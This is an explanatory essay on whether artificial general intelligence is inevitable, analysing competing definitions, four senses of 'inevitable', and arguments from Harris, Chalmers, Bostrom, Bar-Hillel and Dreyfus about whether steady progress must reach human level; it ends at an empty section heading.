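# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable? What the argument from technological progress shows

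## What does it mean to call AGI inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. It could keep a firm's accounts, plan a wedding, argue a legal case or work on an open problem in physics about as well as people do. Many engineers, executives and commentators expect someone to build such a system eventually, because technology keeps improving and the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. They often call AGI inevitable. Critics answer that technology comes from human decisions, and that people can decide not to build AGI. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "inevitable" for claims of very different strength.

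Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act; OpenAI's GPT models are examples. AGI is a level of ability that other kinds of machine might reach, so it could arrive with little contribution from LLMs.

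In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Current systems still fail at some basic tasks, as Google DeepMind's new institute for essays on AGI conceded at its launch in September (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

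### Where the threshold lies

The term AGI dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. It distinguished AGI from expert systems, programs that applied fixed rules within one narrow field. *Position* (2023), which reviews earlier definitions, reports that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists in 2001. It has had no single settled meaning since then.

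Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, now uses a scale that starts with Minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including things only a few people ever manage, such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence lies beyond that. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his proposed test: the system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its details must search for months without finding a weak point. Legg expects Full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI, so even in one person's forecast, the arrival date shifts by years depending on which threshold counts as AGI.

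Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, reserves the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested an "Einstein Test", described by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 must work out general relativity, as Einstein had done by 1915. Hardly any human could pass, so a machine could fully meet Legg's lower definition and still be nowhere near Hassabis's. *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar between the two, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the AI Now Institute cites as an example of commercial logic, instead counted AGI as reached when AI can create $100 billion in profits. A very popular product might do that without being general.

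On the most generous definitions, AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued this in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, because LLMs could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* by treating generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Goertzel, by contrast, has used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and still finds that it lacks a creative spark.

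That release made the confusion public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Legg called such declarations premature, but Gary Marcus has objected to Legg's own use of the term. When Legg once defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks humans can typically do, Marcus argued in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this moved the goalposts from where the two had publicly discussed the term a year earlier.

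If AGI means what Agüera y Arcas means by it, it already exists, and the question is whether its invention was inevitable. If AGI means a machine that could have discovered general relativity, the question is still about the future. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI is inevitable because they define it differently, even if they agree on every fact about every machine.

### Four claims in one word

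Even with the threshold fixed, a speaker who calls AGI inevitable may mean any of four things: that it will come eventually, that it will come unless something prevents it (such as a war, a treaty or a general loss of interest), that it will come by a stated date, or that nobody can stop it.

Suppose a town's residents have talked for years about building a bridge over their river. The bridge is unstoppable only if it would go up whatever they did, and three predictions about it could be true without implying that. The first is that the residents will build it eventually. This is a prediction about what they will choose, and the council could reject the plan indefinitely, even though it won't. The second is that the bridge will go up unless the money runs out or the voters turn against it, which gives two ways to stop it. The third is an engineer's prediction that traffic will cross by 2030,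 based on the signed contract and the lack of objections in town. Even if the engineer is right, the voters could have objected.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let T be the number of years until someone builds the first AGI.

- "Eventually" means that the probability that T is finite, P(T < ∞), is close to 1.
- "Unless something prevents it" means that P(T < ∞ | no obstacle) is close to 1. How likely an obstacle is remains open.
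- "By a stated date" means that P(T ≤ n) is close to 1 for some particular number of years n.
- "Nobody can stop it" means that P(T < ∞ | a) is close to 1 for every course of action a that people could take.

The last of these covers everything people might do, while the others either average over what people will probably do or leave their choices out. It is therefore the easiest to refute. A critic needs only one workable policy under which AGI never arrives, even if nobody is likely to adopt it. To refute the forecasts, a critic has to show that people have a real chance of adopting such a policy, or that the technology will fail for reasons unrelated to policy.

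The words "nobody" and "stop" are also ambiguous. The AI Now Institute describes the feeling that AGI is inevitable as resting on the thought that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. A single company may well be unable to prevent AGI by holding back, but it doesn't follow that all the companies and their governments together are equally powerless. And a group that cannot prevent a technology forever may still be able to delay it for decades, which would matter a great deal to the people living in those decades.

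Someone can think AGI is nearly certain to arrive over many millennia without particularly expecting to live to see it. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year is almost certain to happen within ten thousand years (the chance that it doesn't is about one in 22,000), but it has only about a 1 percent chance of happening in the next ten. This example assumes that the yearly chance doesn't dwindle toward zero, which is open to dispute for AGI.

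In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) bases an argument on this gap. The essay is about superintelligence, and Borretti thinks the belief that it is inevitable is false and harmful. Still, Borretti grants that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity; human extinction is "inevitable" in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. For Borretti, the mistake is to conclude that because machines will probably outthink humans a million years from now, people might as well build such machines today. The same reasoning would make the certainty of eventual death a reason to die now.

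Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that an enthusiast might call AGI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. This is an improvement because a dated claim can be proved wrong. Borretti then denies the dated claim too, mainly because so few people and companies can advance the frontier, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. But this seems to show that governments could halt the industry, not that they will. Someone could consistently hold that AGI is almost sure to arrive within five years and that two governments could prevent it. Adding a date therefore doesn't settle whether "inevitable" means that AGI will arrive or that it must.

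### How the idea grew

The observation behind this argument is older than the computer. Samuel Butler noted in 1863 that machines were improving faster than humans were. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. That didn't happen, which is evidence against Adams's date but tells us very little about whether AGI will eventually arrive.

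In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellectually could design better machines, which could then design even better ones, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument was mainly about what would follow once such a machine existed.

The claim of inevitability itself came later. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological "singularity" was bound to come, a point at which runaway technological progress transforms human life beyond recognition. Vinge thought that the technical process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was not important. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he added a social mechanism to the technical ones, arguing that the advantage of being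 first would be so large that people would stop at nothing to get it. This made it an argument for the strongest claim, since it offered a reason why attempts to hold back would fail.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and read the same pattern into the history of the universe. His "Law of Accelerating Returns" runs from the first chemical structures through life and brains to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. He has called this humanity's destiny. Many critics find this religious, but Borretti more usefully objects that such trend lines extend just as well into other futures, some of them incompatible with each other, so the law cannot show which one is destined.

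In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", knowingly paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Taken literally, this means that any possible technology will be built, whether or not anyone wants it, pays for it or permits it. In 2021 Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable".

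### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, sort the participants into two camps by whether they think AI development will transform society. That question differs slightly from whether anyone will build AGI, but the two overlap a great deal. "Transformationalists" expect AGI and expect it to change everything, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet those expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how certain its members are.

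Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil treat the outcome as settled, while weak transformationalists treat it as likely. Fisher and Severini use the philosopher Nick Bostrom as their example of the weak view. In 2009 Bostrom argued that a "posthuman" future depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He argued that both conditions probably hold, though neither is guaranteed.

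Weak skeptics accept long-range prediction but dispute the shape of the growth curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off at a ceiling. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the leveling off will take. Strong skeptics decline to make long-range predictions. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought there were too many obstacles for such predictions to be worth much, and the economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out. Acemoglu also argued in 2024 that when there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI systems learn mostly from how people act in similar circumstances, and so will not do better than people. That argument doesn't cover mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

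What divides the camps, on Fisher and Severini's account, is three questions that technical expertise cannot settle:

1. Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognize one?
2. Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology at all?
3. Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up, so that progress accelerates, or will the two keep level, or will the bottlenecks win and bring stagnation?

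Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon carries a heavy burden of proof, because the claim requires favorable answers to all three questions, including whether progress is exponential, and its strong form requires certainty about each. This is mostly fair if the claim is that AGI will arrive soon. It asks too much if the claim is only that AGI will arrive eventually, since steady progress might also reach the human level given enough time. Fisher and Severini are also a little too quick to treat the possibility of machine intelligence as a question that evidence can't answer, since building an intelligent machine would be strong evidence that it is possible.

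Fisher and Severini also conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A company or government that thinks AGI is coming regardless has a strong reason to build it before its rivals do. Borretti argues that the belief also influences people who fear the technology, because many AI safety researchers take its arrival as given, work on making superintelligence go well, and rarely discuss preventing it.

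## How does the argument from steady progress run?

People who expect AGI often argue that machines keep getting better, so one day they will be as good as people. Unlike Kurzweil's law, this argument from steady progress doesn't need progress to accelerate or to follow any particular curve. But stated this briefly, it skips several steps, and writers who set it out at length fill them in differently.

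### Two doors

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, asked his audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. He suggested that a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact might cause this. Intelligence and automation are so valuable, he argued, that only the destruction of civilization could permanently stop people from improving their technology. Behind the second door, people keep improving their machines until the machines become smarter than their makers and start to improve themselves.

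Anyone who doubts this, he said, must find a fault in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris supported the first assumption by pointing out that machines already outdo people at narrow tasks, and that the brain, which is only a collection of atoms, thinks flexibly across many domains. He based the second on what people want from intelligence, such as cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, or a better understanding of the economy and the climate. He supported the third by placing a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on a single scale of intelligence, and arguing that the scale very likely extends far beyond von Neumann.

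The case for AGI doesn't depend on the third assumption. Even if humans were at the peak of intelligence, machines could still reach the same level. The assumption matters only for the further step to superintelligence, the real subject of the talk. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, an essay published the year before, Harris even called human-level intelligence a "false goal". His own computer already had superhuman powers of memory and calculation, so he expected an AGI to surpass people as soon as it existed.

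That leaves the first two assumptions and a remark Harris added to them, that the speed of improvement is irrelevant because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". On this view, the argument would stand even if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, failed tomorrow. The argument depends heavily on this remark, which is open to challenge because gains can continue forever while getting ever smaller.

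Harris's argument doesn't specify a rate of progress, so it can't predict a date, and he didn't want it to. In the talk, he called it a "total non sequitur" to dismiss the danger because superintelligence might be 50 or 100 years away. He made the same point ten years later in a podcast that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, where he puzzled over why the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had become worried only when the timeline seemed to shrink sharply. Harris is right that a distant arrival wouldn't refute the forecast. But almost nothing else could refute it either, because however many years pass without AGI, it could still arrive later.

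Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a blog post about the talk, found it more sensible than most arguments of its kind but asked "better at what?", since Harris had spoken of intelligence as a single quality measurable in anything. This objection is a particular problem for a prediction of AGI, because a machine could improve on average every year and still be hopeless at some of the tasks an AGI must handle. AGI would then require progress at each task where machines still lagged, not just "any progress".

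It is also unclear how strong a conclusion Harris meant to draw. At one point in the talk he says that people will eventually build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted". Shortly afterwards he says that the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull", and near the end that people will "inevitably" build superintelligence. The first statement allows for an interruption, but the second suggests that nobody could cause one. The serious examples behind his first door are all catastrophes, and none is a decision to stop. Davey (2016) leaves out the interruption in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Davey writes that anyone who accepts the three assumptions will recognize "the inevitability of superintelligent AI".

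### What counts as an interruption

The philosopher David Chalmers had already named and defined this qualification in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a looser threshold than AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He attached a time limit and the words "absent defeaters" to each. Only the first, which he called the equivalence premise, concerns the arrival of human-level machines. In full, it is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters".

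"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers chose this limit to keep his prediction conservative, at a time when enthusiasts were talking about decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the article, he explained why the route of simulating a brain might take centuries. In what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates", he allowed until 2100 to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another century for whatever structure remained, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

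Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain simulation, and also with the observation that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Both arguments concern what people will one day be able to do, and neither depends much on how quickly machines have been improving. He was downbeat about that pace, conceding that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010 and that researchers had gone through repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment.

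Chalmers also made a weaker assumption than Harris's first. Three of the commentators objected that intelligence is more than information processing, and feared that AI would leave out understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that his argument did not depend on this. A reader can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument, and the brain and evolution still give reason to think that people can build a machine that has it. If a body and a culture are essential, engineers can give the machine those too. Someone could therefore reject Harris's theory of intelligence and still accept the argument from progress.

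The objection to using a single measure of intelligence is harder to dismiss. Chalmers restated his argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming skill, so that it needs no general measure. But the restated argument depends on whether growth in one ability brings growth in the others, which he called a substantive open question.

A defeater, in his definition, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He listed three kinds:

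- **Disasters.** A nuclear war, for example, might set technology back enormously.
- **Disinclination.** As the moment approaches, most people may not want to create AI.
- **Active prevention.** Governments might block the research by legal, financial or military means.

The list rests on the principle that people who have the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favorable. A defeater removes the motivation or makes the circumstances unfavorable, but it does not remove the capacity.

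This is why Chalmers denied that the qualification makes his conclusion trivial. If a defeater were anything that prevents AI, then "there will be AI, absent defeaters" would be nearly empty, and one could say the same of time travel. Under his definition, the difficulty of the problem doesn't count as a defeater. If a rich and peaceful civilization worked eagerly on AI for five hundred years and got nowhere, without any disaster, ban or loss of interest, his prediction would be false.

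The definition is less clear in borderline cases. Chalmers admitted that it can be unclear whether a circumstance keeps people from using a capacity or shows that they never had it, and he gave resource limits as an example. If AI needed more electricity than the world could ever spare, one could describe the shortage either way. Motivation raises a similar problem. If funders gave up after two centuries without success, a defender of the prediction could blame disinclination, even if the funders had lost interest because AI couldn't be built. A fair test would have to count a loss of interest as disinclination only when it had some other cause.

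The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the time limit. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three hundred years, which is far less than the difference between a mouse and a person. The prediction would be much less interesting without its time limit, which Harris's version lacks.

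### Everything research could reach

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is about technology in general. He conjectured that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

The claim is about capabilities, so if one way of achieving something fails, another may work. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. "Important basic" excludes trivial feats, although Bostrom offers no test for what is important or basic enough. The claim also gives no date. On this view, decisions about research funding may change when people obtain a capability, but not which capabilities they eventually obtain. Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. The way people pour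 it determines where the piles build up and how fast, but the box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

Readers sometimes remember a stronger claim than Bostrom's. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain all the technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A single pointless capability that nobody ever bothered to develop would refute this version but not Bostrom's.

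Bostrom insists that his conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might require a technology that physics permits but that is too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. In the box analogy, the first case would be a sealed compartment and the second a lid that somebody holds down over one corner. Bostrom's box has neither, so the analogy illustrates the conjecture but gives no reason to believe it.

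Critics who want people to choose not to build AGI are hoping for the second exception, in which AGI stays undeveloped while medicine and physics keep advancing. Bostrom's answer to this kind of case is that general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough to develop it. This is persuasive for technologies people overlook but less so for those they forbid, because the same advances might also help whoever enforces the ban. Bostrom himself allows that someone could find the underlying idea plausible, doubt that it is strictly true and look for exceptions.

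He adds that people who obtain a capability may not use it in any particular way, or at all. This matters for AGI because Bostrom thinks of technology as information. In his terms, a tractor is an artifact, and the technology is the knowledge of how to make tractors. The conjecture could therefore come true if engineers worked out how to build an AGI and wrote the method down, but never built one. To conclude that an AGI will be built, we also have to assume that somebody who has the knowledge will use it. That assumption is reasonable, since many companies and governments are interested, but it is a claim about people's choices and is not part of the conjecture.

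### The argument in four premises

The strongest common version of the argument combines parts of all three:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence is possible.
2. If it is possible, people can reach it by continuing to improve their machines.
3. Unless something permanently stops this improvement, it will continue for as long as that takes.
4. Nothing will permanently stop it.

Therefore, someone will eventually build AGI.

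"Improvement" here includes new designs as well as larger versions of old ones. Premise 3 is about whether the work would gradually stop on its own as ideas became scarcer and each gain took more effort. Premise 4 is about disasters, bans and lasting changes of mind. The boundary between the two premises is about as blurry as the one Chalmers acknowledged.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Without premise 1, engineers might be working toward something that cannot exist, as inventors did for centuries with perpetual motion. Without premise 2, AGI might be possible but current work might not lead to it, just as breeders could have improved carrier pigeons for a thousand years without producing a telegraph. If premise 3 fails, people run out of money or ideas before they reach AGI, and if premise 4 fails, a war or a treaty stops the work. Someone who gives up only premise 4 can still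 conclude that AGI will arrive unless something stops it, which is roughly the position Chalmers defended.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply a date for AGI, because none of them specifies how fast progress will be. They also don't imply that nobody can stop AGI, since premise 4 is only a prediction that nothing will stop it.

The argument also needs a good deal of confidence in each premise. If T is again the number of years until someone builds the first AGI, then

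P(T < ∞) ≥ P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3),

where P(2 | 1) is the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on. A person who puts each of these at 90 percent gets a product of only about 66 percent. To reach 95 percent, they would have to be nearly 99 percent sure of every premise. The product is a minimum, because AGI could still arrive if a premise were false, for instance through a lucky discovery that had little to do with the ordinary course of improvement. A weak premise therefore makes this a weaker argument for AGI, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that AGI won't come.

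### Which premises past progress supports

The history of computing is direct evidence for premises 2 and 3 at most. It supports premise 3 because AI research has survived several long disappointments, so it may well survive more. It supports premise 2 because the research has kept producing advances, and has come much further since Harris and Chalmers were writing. How much further it can go is a separate question.

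The usual evidence for premise 1 is the brain. Rising benchmark scores don't show that AGI is possible, although each new ability rules out one candidate for something machines could never do. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It treats the physical brain and rising benchmark scores as separate counterarguments and rejects both. Its opponents need only one of the two to succeed, but if they relied on the scores alone, they would have to infer what machines could ever do from what machines have done so far.

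Past progress is even weaker evidence for premise 4. AI research is still going, so its history can't include a permanent stop. Seventy years without one does suggest that permanent stops are uncommon. But the reasons for stopping AI research have changed in that time, since hardly anyone had reason to ban earlier systems such as chess programs.

In public, advocates tend to merge premises 3 and 4 into a story in which technology advances on its own. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Sam Altman tells how, after thousands of years of discovery, people learned to melt sand and turn it into computer chips that can run AI. The paper argues that starting from sand makes the outcome look like a natural process, when it came from the choices of particular firms. Yet Altman also writes that the path ahead is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people could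 withhold any of those. Fisher and Severini notice a similar wavering in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman sometimes seems to treat exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The second explanation supports premise 3 better because it includes a mechanism, but it also makes continued progress depend on conditions that can change.

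Each of the three original authors leaves a different premise without an argument. Bostrom does not argue for premise 1. His conjecture is about what people will do with possible technologies, so it cannot show that AGI is possible. When he discusses copying a human mind onto a computer, he notes that this assumes a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a brain. He says more about premise 4, but some of his points support it and others count against it. A decision to give up technological development would have to be worldwide and last for tens of thousands of years, which he thinks would be hard to achieve. But he also takes human extinction very seriously, and cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30 percent chance within five centuries. However, some of the danger that worries Bostrom would come from superintelligent machines, and a disaster caused by AGI would not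 prevent AGI from being developed.

Chalmers leaves out premise 4 and instead explicitly qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters." He guesses that if anything blocks the path, it will be people's motives, but he finds it far from obvious that anything will. He doesn't need to argue for premise 3, because he holds that, by definition, systems exercise their capacities when no defeater prevents them.

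Harris supports premise 1 by pointing to the brain, and premises 3 and 4 by pointing to the value of intelligence and how large a catastrophe it would take to make people stop. For premise 2 he only asserts that any progress is enough, which confuses continuing to make progress with reaching artificial general intelligence.

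## Does progress that never stops have to reach human level?

Harris said that any progress is enough, provided people keep going. Taken literally, this is false. Suppose a machine's ability stands at 50 on some scale, with human level at 100. It gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, and every later gain is half the one before. The machine improves every year forever, but its gains add up to only 40, so it never passes 90.

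Now suppose the gains shrink more slowly, with 20 points in the first year, 20/2 in the second, 20/3 in the third, and so on. This machine also improves by less each year, yet it passes human level in year seven.

| End of year | Ability if gains halve | Ability if gains are 20/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 88.8 | 95.7 |
| 6 | 89.4 | 99.0 |
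| 7 | 89.7 | 101.9 |

The difference is whether the total gain has a ceiling. If the first gain is a and each later one is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total is a/(1 − r), which here is 20/(1 − ½) = 40. The gains of 20/n are a multiple of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no ceiling. Its third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total eventually passes any number. But the total grows very slowly, and the machine that gains 50 points in seven years would need about a thousand years to gain 150.

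A ceiling doesn't rule out AGI, because it may be above human level. If the halving gains began at 30 instead of 20, they would total 60, and the machine would pass 100 in its third year. Harris's argument works only if future gains add up to more than the remaining gap.

### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

The machines in the table are identical for two years and less than two points apart after three, so a short record of progress isn't enough to tell them apart. A longer record would help. The ratio of each gain to the previous one stays at 1/2 when gains halve, but with gains of 20/n it climbs from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and on toward 1. However, a rising ratio doesn't prove that there is no ceiling. The ratio also rises toward 1 with gains of 20/n² (20, 5, 2.2 and so on), yet their total never exceeds about 33.

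No finite record of progress can show whether it will reach human level, so it helps to know why progress is slowing. If researchers keep adding effort and the easy errors vanish while one kind of hard error stays as common as ever, their method probably has a ceiling. If gains recover whenever a new method replaces an exhausted one, the field as a whole may not have a ceiling, even if each method's progress follows an S-curve. If machines overtake people at one task after another without slowing down near human level, that is also some evidence against a ceiling there.

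The choice of scale can mislead as well. A translation program might get 16 percent of sentences wrong, then 8 percent a year later, then 4, then 2. Its accuracy rises by 8 points, then 4, then 2, and seems to be leveling off. But the number of sentences it translates for each error doubles every year. If human translators get 3 percent wrong, the program overtakes them in the third year on either scale. So a flattening curve of test scores is weak evidence that machines will stay below human level, particularly when the test has a maximum score.

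People also mistake a pause in progress for a limit. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable* is a forum post by someone who expected AGI and tried to make the best case against it. One reader added that AI's abilities depend on the price of computing power, better algorithms and investment. The reader argued that computing power was getting cheaper more slowly than before, that algorithmic gains would shrink once researchers had found the easy ones, and that investment had leveled off since OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Sixteen months after GPT-3, the closest thing to a successor was only marginally better, and the reader concluded that human-level AI was probably far off. The apparent stall was only a gap between models, and both investment and ability soon rose steeply. The argument about inputs was still sensible, and it may yet prove right over the long run.

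### The first-step fallacy

The suspicion that early gains are a poor guide to later ones is nearly as old as AI research. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) reviewed machine translation, a field he had helped to start. In June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, and many of them thought a working system was close. He called this an illusion, arguing that researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the simplest ones.

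Bar-Hillel's best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who is looking for his toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, since it requires knowing the sizes of things as well as the language. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he called the idea "utterly chimerical". He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that might not be enough, because people can infer endlessly many facts that they have never stored.

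Bar-Hillel also warned against the "80% fallacy", a term he borrowed from other translation researchers. He wrote that the last 20 percent of the job would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent would remain out of reach whatever anyone did. This is easy to miss because a Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program that cuts these to about eighty seems to have done nearly all the work. Bar-Hillel was thus predicting that machine translation would stay below human level, which is compatible with endless improvement.

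The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with the phrase "first-step fallacy" and developed the objection in 2012. He argued that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum toward AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The paper also gives later examples, in which admirers or makers described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps toward AI.

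This objection is more fundamental than the one about shrinking gains, because a machine stuck at 90 is at least on the right scale, and Dreyfus doubted that such a scale exists. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* points out that a climber on Everest is closer to the moon than before but has not started the journey in any useful sense. The same post describes the opposite mistake of attacking the real problem directly and getting nowhere, when work on neighboring problems would have brought it within reach. Stuart Dreyfus's example of the monkey is slightly awkward for his side, since humans are also primates and did eventually reach the moon by means other than climbing.

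The natural reply to Dreyfus is that AI research has now taken far more than a first step. A single early success is weak evidence that research is on a path to AGI, because it would be almost as likely on a path to a dead end. Success at many varied tasks is better evidence, especially if skeptics had predicted that machines would fail at them.

As an invented example, suppose machines master a given task with probability 0.9 if current research leads to AGI and 0.6 if it leads to a dead end. One success then multiplies the odds that the research leads to AGI by 1.5, and ten independent successes multiply them by about 58. But if all ten come from the same trick, they raise the odds little more than one success would.

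### How far the gains since 2012 answer Dreyfus

Dreyfus held that common sense was the unexpected obstacle that kept stopping AI, and translation was one of his test cases. *Machine Translation* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024) uses two sentences to show how the methods changed: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program built on fixed grammatical rules processes one sentence at a time and may well interpret "duck" as the bird. A statistical program is more likely to interpret it as the movement, because the word "football" is nearby. An LLM can draw on the whole passage and on patterns from a vast amount of other text.

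Centrone and colleagues conclude that the strong performance of LLMs calls Dreyfus's critique into question, at least for anyone who judges by behavior.

Current LLMs also easily handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's about the pen. Developers trained them on so much text that they acquired something close to the universal encyclopedia he had dismissed. He was right that the dictionary-and-grammar programs of 1960 would never handle such sentences, but wrong to say the same of every imaginable program. His optimistic colleagues correctly believed that a machine could do it, though their early successes were a bad reason to think so, because the solution came from a different line of work. The first-step fallacy is therefore a good objection to extrapolating from one method. It is a weaker objection to the argument from steady progress, which allows people to change methods.

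It is harder to say whether machines have completed the last few percent. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025), a report from an annual conference that compares translation systems, called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. The organizers chose harder source texts, supplied them as whole documents and had professionals mark the errors. On a Slator podcast, Kocmi said that these texts, which included literature, social media posts and error-filled transcripts of speech, exposed far more weaknesses than in earlier years. He considers claims that machines have matched human translators unreliable, but notes that humans also struggle with fatigue and time pressure. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, so a system could meet it and still make mistakes.

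The gains have also been uneven, and are especially large where a computer can easily check the answer, as in much programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time at such programming tasks that would take a person years or decades, as long as the tasks require few new ideas. The same author puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, roughly double the earlier estimate.

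At least as far as behavior goes, this answers Dreyfus's claim that common sense would keep blocking progress. It doesn't yet rule out a narrower version of his objection, in which current methods master tasks whose results a computer can check and then stall on work that takes judgment.

### The chance that it never comes

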